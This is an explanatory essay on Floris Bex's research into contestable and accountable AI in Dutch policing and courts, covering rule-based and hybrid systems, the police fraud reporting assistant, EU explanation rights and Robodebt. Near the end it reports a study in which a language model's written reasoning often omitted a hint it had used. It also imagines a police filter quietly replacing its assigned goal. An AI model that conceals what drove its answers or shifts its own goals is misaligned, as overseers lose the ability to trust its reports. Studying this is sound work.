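# Floris Bex on contestable and accountable AI in public institutions

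## What Bex asks of AI used by the state

Floris Bex is a Dutch researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and law. He is Professor of Innovation in AI and Law at Utrecht University and scientific director of the National Police Lab AI, which the Dutch police run with three universities. He studies how police forces, courts and other public bodies use AI. He thinks they may use it if the people affected can learn the reasons for a decision and dispute them, and if those reasons are legally sound. These conditions also apply to the systems he builds for the police.

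In *AI & Recht*, his inaugural lecture of 20 March, Bex (2026) describes a career between two faculties that had little interest in each other. He began a degree in AI at Utrecht in 1998 and moved to the law faculty in Groningen in 2005 for a doctorate with Henry Prakken. His thesis applied argumentation logic to criminal evidence. In this formal logic, rules have exceptions, and arguments for and against a conclusion compete. For instance, a photograph of the suspect or a witness statement supports a conclusion until someone shows that the photograph is forged or the witness was mistaken.

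The Schiedam park murder was in the news at the time. Serious mistakes by police and prosecutors had put the wrong person in prison for more than four years, and Bex hoped that a logic of evidence could help prevent such errors. But real cases did not fit the schemas, and one of his supervisors, the legal psychologist Peter van Koppen, called him and his colleagues "schema builders". The work did reach detectives and judges, but as course material for the police academy and as a contribution to new standards for reasoned criminal judgments.

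Software came later, after Bex returned to Utrecht's computer science department in 2014. Ron Boelsma, who scouted innovations for the police, wanted to avoid what he called "dumb AI", meaning programs that predict crime from correlations and explain nothing. In 2019 the police, Utrecht University, the University of Amsterdam and Delft University of Technology founded the Police Lab. It started with six doctoral candidates and has since had more than twenty, who work at both the police and a university. Bex's background shows in its programme. ICAI's *Police AI Lab* lists reasoning with legal arguments and crime scenarios among the lab's three core themes. From 2018 he also held a Tilburg University chair, which the Oost-Brabant District Court and the Council for the Judiciary supported. He gave it up when he took the Utrecht chair on 1 March 2025, which Utrecht University's *Police and the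 judiciary should themselves take responsibility* describes as divided between computer science and law.

### Rules, patterns and mixtures of the two

Bex uses income tax to explain the kinds of AI. In the 1980s the field's showpiece was the expert system, a program in which people write knowledge as rules, such as the rule that if you have income, you owe tax on it. This is knowledge-based AI. Bex recalls that expectations were as high as they are for AI today, until it became clear that doctors and lawyers do more than apply rules, and investors left. The programs stayed in use, but people stopped calling them AI once they no longer seemed magical, and now see a program that calculates a tax bill as ordinary, useful software.

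Machine learning, which Bex also calls data-driven AI, starts from past cases. If the word "self-employed" appears on many tax returns that ended in a high assessment, the program learns the association and predicts a high assessment for Bex when he enters the word. The prediction may well be right, but no rule of tax law makes anyone owe more because of a word on a form, and the prediction contains no legal premise that a person could dispute.

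Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, learns patterns between words and can give a well-phrased legal argument for its answer. Bex's example is a buyer who has paid for a parcel that never came and asks ChatGPT whether to report fraud. The advice sounds like law, he says, but the program has only predicted a likely answer, which may draw on American law or on rulings that do not exist. *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*, Bex's 2023 position paper, cites tests in which models applied statutes badly. Models have improved fast since then, so objections based on such errors weaken over time. But however rarely a model errs, the persuasive argument it gives for an answer may not be what produced that answer.

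A hybrid system combines rules and learned patterns. In the most common type, according to Bex, the system uses machine learning to extract facts from text and then applies legal rules to reason about them. A tax office could use a model to find the amounts in letters and receipts, and rules to do the calculation. Bex's own example is the Dutch police's fraud reporting assistant, an online tool that advises people whether to report online trade fraud.

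### One phrase, and what became of it

Bex was president of the International Association for AI and Law in 2023. *AI, Law and beyond* (Bex, 2024), the printed version of his presidential address, makes the mild claim that purely data-driven techniques are not always suited to complex legal decisions, because such decisions have to be "transparent, contestable and in line with the law". He repeats these words later in the address and in the position paper. The three requirements apply to decisions rather than to the software behind them, so in principle meeting them could depend more on how careful the officials are than on how good the program is.

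Bex's wording had changed by 2025, when he told Utrecht University on his appointment that legal AI systems "must reason and act transparently and in accordance with the law". The subject is now the system, and the word "contestable" is missing. The 2026 lecture has no Dutch equivalent of the word either. In it Bex calls transparency a pillar of the rule of law and points out that the law requires an explanation everyone can understand when AI contributes to a decision. This doesn't show that he has dropped the idea of contestability, since people who want to know why the police suspect them presumably want to respond. But in the later texts he discusses receiving reasons and doesn't say what a person can do with them.

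Bex makes this demand while refusing to take sides in the debate over AI. He calls that debate an "algorithmic drama", a term he borrows from the scholar Malte Ziewitz, in which AI is either the hero or the villain. As he portrays them, optimists believe that better AI will remove the risks of AI, while pessimists want regulation and perhaps bans. In the position paper he counts his own research community among the optimists and advises it to combine rules with machine learning, test systems with the people who use them, and work with other disciplines. At the end of the 2026 lecture he remarks that he used to have to explain at birthday parties what AI was, and now has to account for why and how he uses it at the police.

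This middle position is less neutral than it sounds. Bex assumes that the police will use AI and discusses on what terms they should do so, and he directs a laboratory of which the police are a founding partner. But he does not leave the setting of limits to others. He says in the lecture that one need not wait for the European Commission before setting them.

### Five notions that are easy to confuse

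Much of the argument depends on the differences between transparency, explanation and justification, words that people often use interchangeably. If the tax office publishes the fact that a model helps select returns for checking, that is transparency, which means that information about a system, its use or its rules is available to others. If it tells a taxpayer that the word "self-employed" raised her score, she has an explanation, an account of why the system gave this output. She still lacks a justification, which consists of reasons that show a decision is right under the law, such as the article that taxes her income and the evidence that she earned it. An inspector can write a sound justification without knowing how the model works, and a perfect explanation can reveal that there was no legal reason for the decision.

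Contestability means that she can dispute the decision on its facts, its rules or its reasoning, and have it changed. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to answer for the decision and face consequences if it was wrong. One can exist without the other, as when the office quietly corrects her assessment and nobody ever answers for the error.

In the presidential address, Bex distinguishes openness about a single decision from openness about how police officers use a system or how the organisation follows the rules on AI. He does not define contestability in the address or the position paper. He treats it as an open research question how officials can give reasons for partly automated decisions so that people can contest them, and he refers the reader to the legal scholar Marco Almada.

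He is not alone in this. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found that ethical guidelines for AI call for contestability without explaining what it is or how a person should go about it. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, examines the legal right to have a human intervene in an automated decision. He finds it unclear whether the right covers only decisions made without any human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Even where the right clearly applies, people may lack the information to use it, and the human who intervenes may have biases of their own. Almada proposes "contestability by design", which requires developers to provide for disputes at every stage of a system's life instead of adding a complaints form at the end. At a minimum, he argues, users and third parties must be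 able to "effectively seek human intervention", a phrase that *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes.

That minimum is a channel that people may not use. *Designing for Contestation* also reports a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal against a decision, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, objects on principle that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or a general protest against the outcome.

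Bex's own argumentation logic would supply part of what is missing. In such a logic, an opponent can deny a premise, point to an exception to a rule, or argue for the opposite conclusion. One could call a decision contestable when the person affected can see which of these moves are open to them and a successful move changes the result. The first condition can be met through the system's design, but the second depends on an official or judge with the power and the duty to change the decision, which no logic can provide.

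### What a person would need in three cases

How much information is enough depends on the dispute. *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems* (Metikoš, 2024) lists what a party to a court case could challenge when a judge relies on a computer-generated profile: the factors the system considers, the accuracy of the data about the person, the correlations the algorithm found, and the weight each factor received. Metikoš writes about courts, but the list also applies to the three people in Bex's examples.

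The suspect in the 2026 lecture wants to know why the police suspect him. If a program matched his face to a photograph, he needs to see the photograph and the match, and to know the offence. He can then argue that the picture is fake or shows someone else. Bex studied this kind of dispute in his thesis. A risk score is harder to contest because there is no witness or picture to discredit. The suspect then needs everything on Metikoš's list, but the police may have good grounds to withhold it during the investigation.

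The same lecture gives the example of a taxpayer whose return the tax authority selects for an extra check. Nobody has yet decided that she owes anything, and the legal reasons for a later assessment wouldn't explain why her return was selected. For that she needs the selection criteria and the data the authority held about her. If she suspects discrimination, she also needs figures on whom else the model selected, because her own file can't show unequal treatment. The authority can object that publishing its criteria would teach people to evade them. Metikoš reports that Uber used this argument before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal when drivers sought an explanation of its fraud detection.

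The third person, a defence lawyer in the presidential address, asks why the algorithm marked this particular message, out of 10,000, as very probably written by her client. Bex describes two techniques from the Police Lab for explaining how a program classifies text. One highlights the sentence that led to the classification. The other rewrites the message until the classification changes, for example by replacing "I paid him" with "I did not pay him".

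Both would help the lawyer spot a silly reason, but neither gives her what she needs most, the program's error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the program wrongly marks one in every thousand messages by other people. Among 10,000 such messages, it would mark about ten. If her client wrote one message and the program finds it, about ten of the eleven marks are wrong. The lawyer therefore needs to know the error rate on messages like these and how many others the program marked, and she needs access to the program so that her own expert can test it. Even then, she is doing work that the police should have done earlier. Metikoš warns against leaving the people affected by inaccurate systems to fix them, and wants systems audited before anyone uses them.

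### Which rights exist at the end of 2026

The oldest of the relevant rights is the right to a justified decision, which isn't specific to computers. Dutch administrative law requires public bodies to base their decisions on sound reasons and to state them, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights puts a similar duty on the Union's own administration. Kätliin Lember, whose research Bex mentions in the lecture, studies what that duty requires when an algorithm plays a part. The duty helps the taxpayer challenge an assessment, but it helps her less against being selected for a check, because selection usually comes before any formal decision.

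The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, goes further for fully automated decisions. Article 22(3) gives people a right to contest them, and Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which Bex cites. A phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. It also held that the explanation is meant to help people contest the decision. Of Bex's three people, only the taxpayer might benefit, because criminal investigations fall under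 a separate directive. She can invoke the ruling only if the selection affected her significantly and no official had a real part in it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act closes some of this gap. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right also covers decisions in which a human took part, and the organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation. The Act counts many police uses as high-risk, including tools that assess the reliability of evidence. It is debatable whether a program that searches messages counts as high-risk. The taxpayer is again not covered, because a recital to the Act excludes systems used for tax authorities' administrative procedures from the law-enforcement category.

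In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems in law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their supervision. The postponed sections cover documentation, human oversight and the duties of organisations that use such systems. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. For example, they forbid the police to predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime.

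The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to the wording reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as well as the instructions that a supplier must give the police so that they can explain an output. A suspect who invoked Article 86 today would formally have a right, but it would be hard to establish whether that right yet entitles them to anything. The wait may be even longer for older systems, because the original Act of 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

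## Why he finds rule-based and hybrid systems easier to challenge

A right to an explanation is of little use if the system behind a decision contains no legal reasons that anyone could explain. Bex's case for explicit rules begins with this problem. He makes it in pieces, across several texts, and it comes down to five steps:

1. A legal decision has to rest on legal reasons.
2. People can dispute a decision only if they know those reasons.
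3. In a system built on explicit rules, people can read the reasons.
4. Correlations that a program has learned from past cases contain no such reasons.
5. So explicit rules should do the legal reasoning, even where machine learning does other work.

Bex writes in *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law* that legal decisions need "more than just correlations". In his presidential address, he asks why anyone should learn correlations when explicit rules already exist. He would still use machine learning to read free text, which rules handle badly.

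### Predicting a judgment is not judging

Bex defends the need for legal reasons most fully in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (2021), written with his former supervisor, Henry Prakken. They ask what a judge learns from a program that predicts how a court will decide. Such programs can be fairly accurate. One correctly predicted 70% of US Supreme Court decisions from data such as the kind of case, its date and the lower court it came from. Others reached 75 to 80% for the European Court of Human Rights by finding word patterns in case texts. But neither the date of a case nor a word pattern is a legal reason to decide it for one side.

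Suppose a program has been right in 80% of past cases and now predicts that the claimant will win. Bex and Prakken argue that we cannot infer from this that four out of five judges would find for the claimant. Applying the figure to future cases assumes that judges keep deciding on the same grounds, that the mix of cases stays the same, and that the program got its earlier results for the right reasons. Even then, the figure describes a group of cases, and the judge knows much more about this case than which group it belongs to.

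They compare the judge to someone drawing from an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. With no other information, the chance of drawing red is 80%. But if the person who filled the urn says that the blue balls went in last and nobody shook it, someone who still bets that the top ball is red is ignoring what they know. Likewise, a judge who has read the file has to think about the particulars of the case, and after that the prediction adds nothing.

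Bex and Prakken distinguish programs that predict judges' decisions from those that doctors consult because they recognise skin cancer better than doctors can. The doctor and the program perform the same task, and a microscope shows which of them was right. A judge, however, decides the case, while the program predicts what the judge will decide, and its prediction counts as a success even when that decision is a legal mistake. As they put it, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." They conclude that judges should not use predictors that cannot give legal grounds. If a program can give them, the judge should consider the grounds and ignore the program's success rate.

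The point about different tasks is stronger than the one about the urn. The urn argument assumes that people who know more about a case also judge it better, but Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) found that simple formulas usually did at least as well as clinicians who knew the individual patients. However, Meehl could check predictions against what later happened to the patients, and a judgment can't be checked against an outcome in that way.

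The argument also applies to only part of police work. Bex and Prakken leave out programs that estimate the risk of reoffending, because these don't predict a court's decision. The same goes for programs that match faces or attribute messages to a suspect. Whether a suspect wrote a message is a question of fact, which the criminal code doesn't settle. The case for explicit rules in such tools needs a different argument.

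### One complaint, step by step

The fraud reporting assistant is Bex's main example of rules at work. The police receive about 60,000 reports of alleged online trade fraud a year, and staff used to check all of them by hand, including those from people who had merely received the wrong product. The assistant has been in use since 2018. The subject suits rules because the answer depends on Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code and on police policy. In the simplified version that Bex presents, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

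- If the buyer paid, the seller did not send the product and the seller used deception, it is possibly fraud.
- If the seller gave a false location or used a false website, the seller used deception.
- If nothing arrived and the buyer has waited for it, the seller did not send the product.
- Exception: if there was a delivery failure, one can't conclude that the seller did not send it.

A woman writes in her own words that she paid, that nothing arrived and that the seller's location was false. The assistant extracts these three facts. The false location is enough to conclude deception. But the parcel may still be on its way, so the assistant can't yet conclude that the seller never sent it.

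The assistant could now ask her whether the website was also false, whether there was a delivery failure, and whether she waited. A false website would only prove deception again. A delivery failure would defeat the conclusion that the seller sent nothing, but the assistant hasn't drawn that conclusion yet. Only her answer about waiting can still change the outcome. If she did wait, the assistant can infer possible fraud, and the question about delivery failure becomes relevant because the answer could now change that conclusion.

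Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*, call a conclusion stable when no further information can change it. Checking for stability is hard because the program has to consider the effect of every possible combination of missing answers. A standard algorithm took several minutes, too long for someone filling in a form, so they developed an approximation that takes almost no time. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025) later found an exact method that is fast enough for online use. This matters to the complainant because a tool that stopped asking too soon could give her advice that one more answer would have overturned.

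Suppose she says that she has not waited. The assistant advises her not to file a report and explains that it can't accept the conclusion "fraud" because the observation that she waited is missing. She can dispute the facts, for instance by saying that she misread the question and ordered the product two months ago. She can also dispute the rule by asking why she should wait for a parcel from a seller whose address doesn't exist. If the assistant had relied on the exception, she could reply that the seller forged the courier's message about a failed delivery.

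People can dispute a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a loan applicant can contest a refusal whatever the reason for it. But knowing the reasons helps people work out which evidence to bring. An applicant who learns that her career breaks counted against her can show that her employer encouraged her to take them for training.

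The complainant can most easily respond to advice they disagree with by ignoring it and filing the report anyway, which the assistant allows. The example shows how a design can make clear which points people can dispute. It is weaker evidence that disputing them changes a decision, because the assistant only advises and a police case worker decides what happens to the report.

### A clear rule and a wrong result

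According to Bex, the assistant's advice matched what case workers would have recommended in 80 to 90% of cases; the address puts the figure at around 90%. If those rates held for all 60,000 reports, the assistant and the case workers would disagree about 6,000 to 12,000 of them a year. Agreement with case workers is also the kind of measure that Bex and Prakken distrust in predictors of judgments, since case workers make mistakes too. It shows that the assistant reproduces police practice fairly well, but not how often the advice is legally correct.

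Some errors will arise when the system extracts facts from a complaint, before it applies any rules. Bex counts the assistant as a hybrid, and his group tried machine learning for this step. He calls the results "acceptable", but the deployed version relies mainly on regular expressions, text patterns that programmers write by hand. A crude pattern that looks for "paid" would also match "he says I never paid". The system would then apply the rules correctly to a false fact, and the explanation would look sound to anyone who didn't compare it with the original complaint.

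Programmers can at least read such a pattern and correct it, which is harder with a learned model. In that respect the deployed assistant is easier to check than a true hybrid would be. It is therefore weak evidence of how contestable hybrids are, because a learned model would make the fact-finding step opaque again. Whichever technique extracts the facts, a complainant would need to see them next to her own words.

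Bex points out that a complex set of rules allows many different explanations of one result, so he warns against the common assumption that knowledge-based systems are "inherently explainable". The assistant could show the complainant which observation is missing, list every rule it tried, or describe what would have led to the opposite advice. Someone has to choose which explanation to give, and that choice affects which objection occurs to her.

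The worst failure is a rule that everyone can understand but that differs from the law. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing and was entitled to benefits. The agency then demanded the supposed overpayment back.

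The law required the agency to look at what people had actually earned in each fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The court later counted at least A$1.7 billion in such debts, which the agency had raised against about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

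Robodebt used no machine learning, and its calculation was simple. This helps Bex's case a little, because lawyers could see what was wrong. From 2017 the tribunal member Terry Carney set debts aside, ruling that an average did not prove them. But the agency neither appealed his rulings nor stopped using averages for everyone else. An explicit rule makes an unlawful policy easier to find, but it also lets an office apply that policy to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stops it.

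Bex limits the claim to bounded domains, where the law is "relatively simple, static and known". Elsewhere, experts need a lot of time to write down their knowledge, and rules handle open-ended legal concepts badly. Deception is one such concept, and the simplified model recognises only two forms of it. It would miss a seller with a real address and a real website who advertises a camera he never owned. Anyone who reads the rules can at least see the gap, and the police can add a third form. But such a list would be much harder to write for "reasonable suspicion" or "the best interests of the child".

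### Whether a learned model can give its reasons

Bex's own laboratory has produced much of the evidence that learned models can be explained. Its methods for highlighting the decisive sentence in a message, or rewriting the message until the classification changes, work on models that contain no legal rules. In the highlighting method, the model itself generates the reason. The method uses whole sentences because they make more sense to people than scattered words. The Police Lab has also built Explabox, a toolkit that lets data scientists inspect a model's data and test whether the output changes when they alter the input, for example by adding spelling mistakes, changing Dutch names to English ones or replacing every pronoun with "she" or "her".

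These explanation techniques help the people who build and audit a model more than the people it affects. Leofante and colleagues give the example of a bank that requires continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. A common type of explanation would show an applicant that her career break lowered her chances. If she could see the rule, she could make the much stronger argument that it penalises people who take parental leave. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) likewise find that current explanation methods are not abstract enough and are poor at including background knowledge. They propose a tool that lets users add such knowledge as constraints.

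Bex's group also adds knowledge in *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025), which presents a program that defends a model's predictions the way lawyers argue from precedent. Suppose a model classifies an incident with ten deaths and a sophisticated weapon as terrorism. The program cites an earlier terrorist incident with five deaths and a simple weapon. An imagined opponent objects that sophisticated weapons point away from terrorism. The program replies that the higher death toll compensates for this, citing an expert's rule that it does so whenever at least four people died. An analyst can challenge the precedent, the comparison or the threshold of four deaths.

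This explanation is far easier to argue with than a list of scores, but it may not be why the model predicted "terrorism", since the method needs no access to the model's inner workings. Peters and colleagues bring the explanation closer to how the model works by using the model's own importance scores to determine which features outweigh others. They also guarantee that the program can justify every prediction, if necessary by letting it dismiss a difference without anything to compensate for it. They call this default "somewhat unsatisfactory but necessary". With such a guarantee, a method would also have justified the opposite prediction, provided there was a precedent for it.

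In a follow-up from August 2026, *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, Peters, Bex and Prakken use arguments to classify cases directly, without a black-box model. They drop the guarantee, which they now call "neither necessary nor desirable". On COMPAS, a well-known American dataset about reoffending, the better of their two versions still found winning arguments for both outcomes in 86% of cases. In the 14% where only one side could win, it was right about 75% of the time, against 71% for the best conventional model they tried. On terrorism data, it did clearly worse overall than the conventional models. Peters and colleagues add that nobody has yet tested whether users find such arguments easier to understand.

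Assessing a decision only by its written reasons, as the law does with judges' rulings, works where the law allows only one outcome, because a sound justification is then sufficient no matter who or what found it. Where both outcomes are defensible, as in most of the COMPAS cases, something other than the stated argument settled the matter. If that was the person's surname, a legally sound justification would hide the discrimination.

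### Language models since 2023

Generative AI challenges Bex's argument more than any of these techniques, because it can state legal reasons in fluent prose. In 2023, Bex wrote that data-driven systems "do not perform, or understand, legal reasoning", although he said in a footnote that it was debatable whether language models could reason. He was firmer in March 2026, when he denied in *AI & Recht* (Bex, 2026) that ChatGPT does any legal weighing. He says an AI will base its answers on arguments only if people supply Dutch law and the logic of legal argument.

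This no longer holds as a general claim about what such systems can do. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. AI systems have since proved results that had been open problems. Developers train language models to predict text, but that doesn't mean the models can't reason. Bex's position paper itself mentions neural networks that learn to solve argumentation problems and can output their reasoning along with the conclusion.

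Success in mathematics doesn't show that a system can be trusted in law. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust the system that found it, but no program can check in the same way whether a seller's conduct was deceptive. In a bounded domain, explicit rules could provide part of that check. A language model could read the complaint and propose an argument, and a rule-based system could apply the fraud rules to test whether the conclusion follows. This would keep Bex's division of labour without relying on his premise that the model can't reason.

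Tests of language models on legal questions have given mixed results. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. GPT-4o was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, whereas the judges were influenced by sympathy. This counts against the view that only people reason from law, but the result comes from one case and a model that newer ones have long surpassed. Bex now supervises a project on the question at AlgoSoc, a publicly funded Dutch research programme. *Correct Legal Reasoning in Artificial Intelligence* sets out plans to compare language models with standards of legal reasoning in 2026 and 2027. It calls the models' abilities "poorly understood", which is more cautious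 than the lecture.

Better reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints at the answer to test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since replaced by newer models, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Checking a model's legal argument against the law would therefore catch bad reasons only if the model stated them. To find unstated reasons, someone has to test the model from outside, for instance by using Explabox to change only the names in a thousand complaints and see where the advice changes.

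## Who decides and who answers for the result

Public bodies that use AI usually promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who makes the final decision or at least checks it. Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex (2023), in *Wat doet het ertoe dat je een mens bent?* ("What does it matter that you are human?"), point out that people who call for this often don't make clear why they want it. They note, for example, that people object to police dogs on grounds of proportionality or animal welfare, but hardly anyone minds that the dogs act on their own. An autonomous robot dog does make people uneasy, though they find it hard to explain why. The concrete problems people name with police AI are usually bias, inaccuracy or programming errors, which can also occur in systems that are not autonomous.

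Testerink and his co-authors, who all worked at the Police Lab, therefore look for problems that autonomy itself causes. The police already leave many small choices to software, such as whether a photo on a seized phone is relevant. The amount of data grows faster than the number of staff, and thousands of police employees will retire in the coming years. Without automation, investigators leave whole data sources unread, so some of these choices don't get made.

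### Four kinds of autonomy

The article applies an existing classification of four kinds of autonomy to a program that finds death threats in chat messages from encrypted phones.

| Autonomy over | What the system can determine | In the death-threat filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Which data it uses | People choose and prepare the messages, but the filter can disregard some of the words |
| Model | How it gets from data to an output | People chose a neural network and a training method, and the filter learned from examples what a threat looks like |
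| Choices | Whether it carries out a choice itself | The filter selects messages, and people decide what to do about them |
| Goals | What it tries to achieve | None, because people decided that it should look for death threats |

The filter would have autonomy over goals if it inferred from the analysts' behaviour that messages from certain people were more useful than threats, and started delivering those messages. Testerink and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this did not happen at the Dutch police.

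Autonomy over choices is a matter of degree. The filter arrests nobody, but it has some autonomy because it decides which messages count as relevant, and this influences the people who act on them. If it selects 500 messages out of a million, a detective can reject any of the 500 but will never read a threat among the other 999,500. Human oversight, meaning that a person can check, reject or correct what a system does, then covers false alarms but not the threats the system missed.

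### A wrong score in two systems

Autonomy over the model can create what the article calls a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody can answer for a system's choices because nobody made or understood them. The idea goes back to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on learning machines. Testerink and colleagues mean responsibility in a fundamental sense and leave legal liability aside. They compare two imaginary systems that give suspects a risk score. For system A, an expert writes down how combinations of factors relate to risk, and a programmer turns this into code. System B learns from a dataset of past cases and the scores people gave them.

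Suppose a woman moves house three times in a year to escape a violent ex-partner, and both systems give her a high score because of the moves. With system A, she can raise this with the expert, who may reply that people who move often are hard to find, but will then have to admit that the rule overlooks people who are fleeing. If the expert wrote "five times" and the programmer typed "three", the programmer has to answer for the score.

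With system B, the expertise is implicit in the old scores. The officers who gave them didn't know that a program would learn from them, and nobody can tell whose scores led B to count house moves. The data scientist can answer for the learning method, but developers often get only limited access to police data, so she may never have seen the cases. She can show that B performs well without being able to explain why its choices make sense in police work. The officers who use B's scores may not be experts on risk, and the experts probably don't know how B works.

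This account leaves out the official who decided to use B. She can't explain the woman's score either, but others can make her explain why she introduced a system whose scores nobody can explain, what error rate she accepted, and what she arranged for people it misjudges. If she can lose her post over the answers, somebody is accountable for B in the ordinary sense. The vacuum is therefore narrower than the article suggests, but the woman still has no reason for her particular score, and she needs one to dispute it.

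System A also has a weakness, because its expert may be one of the thousands who are about to retire. The rule about three moves would then stay in the code, perhaps with nobody who remembers why the number was three. A successor can still read the rule and defend it, change it or scrap it, whereas whoever takes over B inherits little more than performance figures. But someone has to be given the job of reviewing the rule, since Robodebt's rule was also easy to read and the agency kept applying it.

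People who are able to answer for a result may still be unwilling to. Fest and colleagues (2023) found that data professionals in the police use various arguments to distance themselves from their responsibilities or play them down. The programmer of system A could do this as easily as the data scientist of system B.

Human oversight of an algorithm can let the people who chose to use it shift blame to the people who operate it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced disciplinary measures. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was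 wrong 96% of the time. Green holds him and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

### Limits and values that people have to supply

Testerink and colleagues propose limiting by design what a system may do. Their example is the fraud reporting assistant, which may ask a complainant only for information that the fraud rules make relevant. Designers could add preferences, such as using public data over personal data, and the police might then collect less about people than they do now. They argue that the vacuum becomes smaller because such a system can't make unexpected choices.

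This works well for the assistant because its designers could state in advance what makes a question relevant. It would help less with system B. The police could forbid B to use nationality, or rule that a high score may lead to a closer look but never directly to an arrest. Such limits reduce the harm a wrong score can do, and whoever set them can answer for them, but nobody can use them to explain why the woman's changes of address raised her score.

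People also have to supply the norms and values. Testerink and colleagues imagine a program that learns to rank fraud reports for follow-up by the amount of money lost. The police also care how vulnerable the victim is, but the algorithm may treat that as noise. Somebody has to know that vulnerability matters and check whether the model takes it into account. The article recommends discussions, which the police call "ethics tables", where people from different backgrounds work out what to change in the technology, its surroundings and its users' behaviour.

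The article's reason is that AI cannot reason with norms and values and that no generally accepted technique for this exists. This is partly out of date, since language models can now write at length about why a vulnerable victim should come first. But even a model that did this very well would have no authority to decide how to weigh a victim's vulnerability against a large loss. That is a policy choice, for which the police have to answer to the public. The article's answer to its title is that only people can sense what kinds of choices the police have to make and how to make them. Progress in AI could undermine this claim because it is about ability, so authority would be a firmer basis for the same conclusion.

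### What staff did with the advice

Several studies from Bex's circle looked at what happens when police and court staff receive recommendations from a system. Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer did an ethnographic study in the police department that handles reports of online trade fraud. Case workers used to pick the facts out of each complaint by hand and email the complainant with further questions. The fraud reporting assistant took over this work. It also gave case workers the recommendation it had given the citizen, but without the explanation, because its developers had built that only into the citizens' interface.

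In Bex's summary of the results, the case workers welcomed the structured information, which left them more time for cases that needed nuanced judgment. But they ignored the recommendation, and one of their main reasons was that it came without a rationale.

The second study took place at a Dutch court that deals with more than 50 appeals against traffic fines a week. Paralegals spend about 20 minutes preparing each one, or some 17 hours a week in total. Kolkman, Bex and colleagues helped to develop a system for the paralegals and studied its use through interviews, observations, documents and an experiment with users (*Justitia ex machina*, 2024). The system extracts the main facts from the file, checks whether the deadlines were met, finds similar cases and predicts the outcome, for example that the judge will lower the fine. Three paralegals tested it extensively. They liked the overview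 and the similar cases, but they found the prediction useless without an explanation and read the arguments themselves.

Bex concludes from the two studies that such staff "want to remain in control" and don't blindly follow unexplained recommendations. He adds that this runs contrary to both the hopes and the fears people have about systems that predict outcomes. But when Kolkman and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the system in the court study, they found that using it affected what legal experts decided. The effect may have come from the list of similar cases rather than the prediction, or people may have underestimated how much the prediction influenced them. Either way, what staff say about a tool is not enough to establish that it doesn't affect their decisions.

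The two studies also don't show that staff would have followed the advice if it had come with reasons, since neither group received any. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested the effect of explanations directly. It found that police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own intuitive judgment, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. Selten's 2021 master's thesis, which Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen supervised, used a survey experiment with a mock algorithm and 124 officers. Bex discusses the 2023 study when describing a system that predicts where fleeing suspects will drive, and he calls the participants dispatchers. An officer answering a survey is under less pressure than a dispatcher during a chase, so the result may not fully apply to dispatchers.

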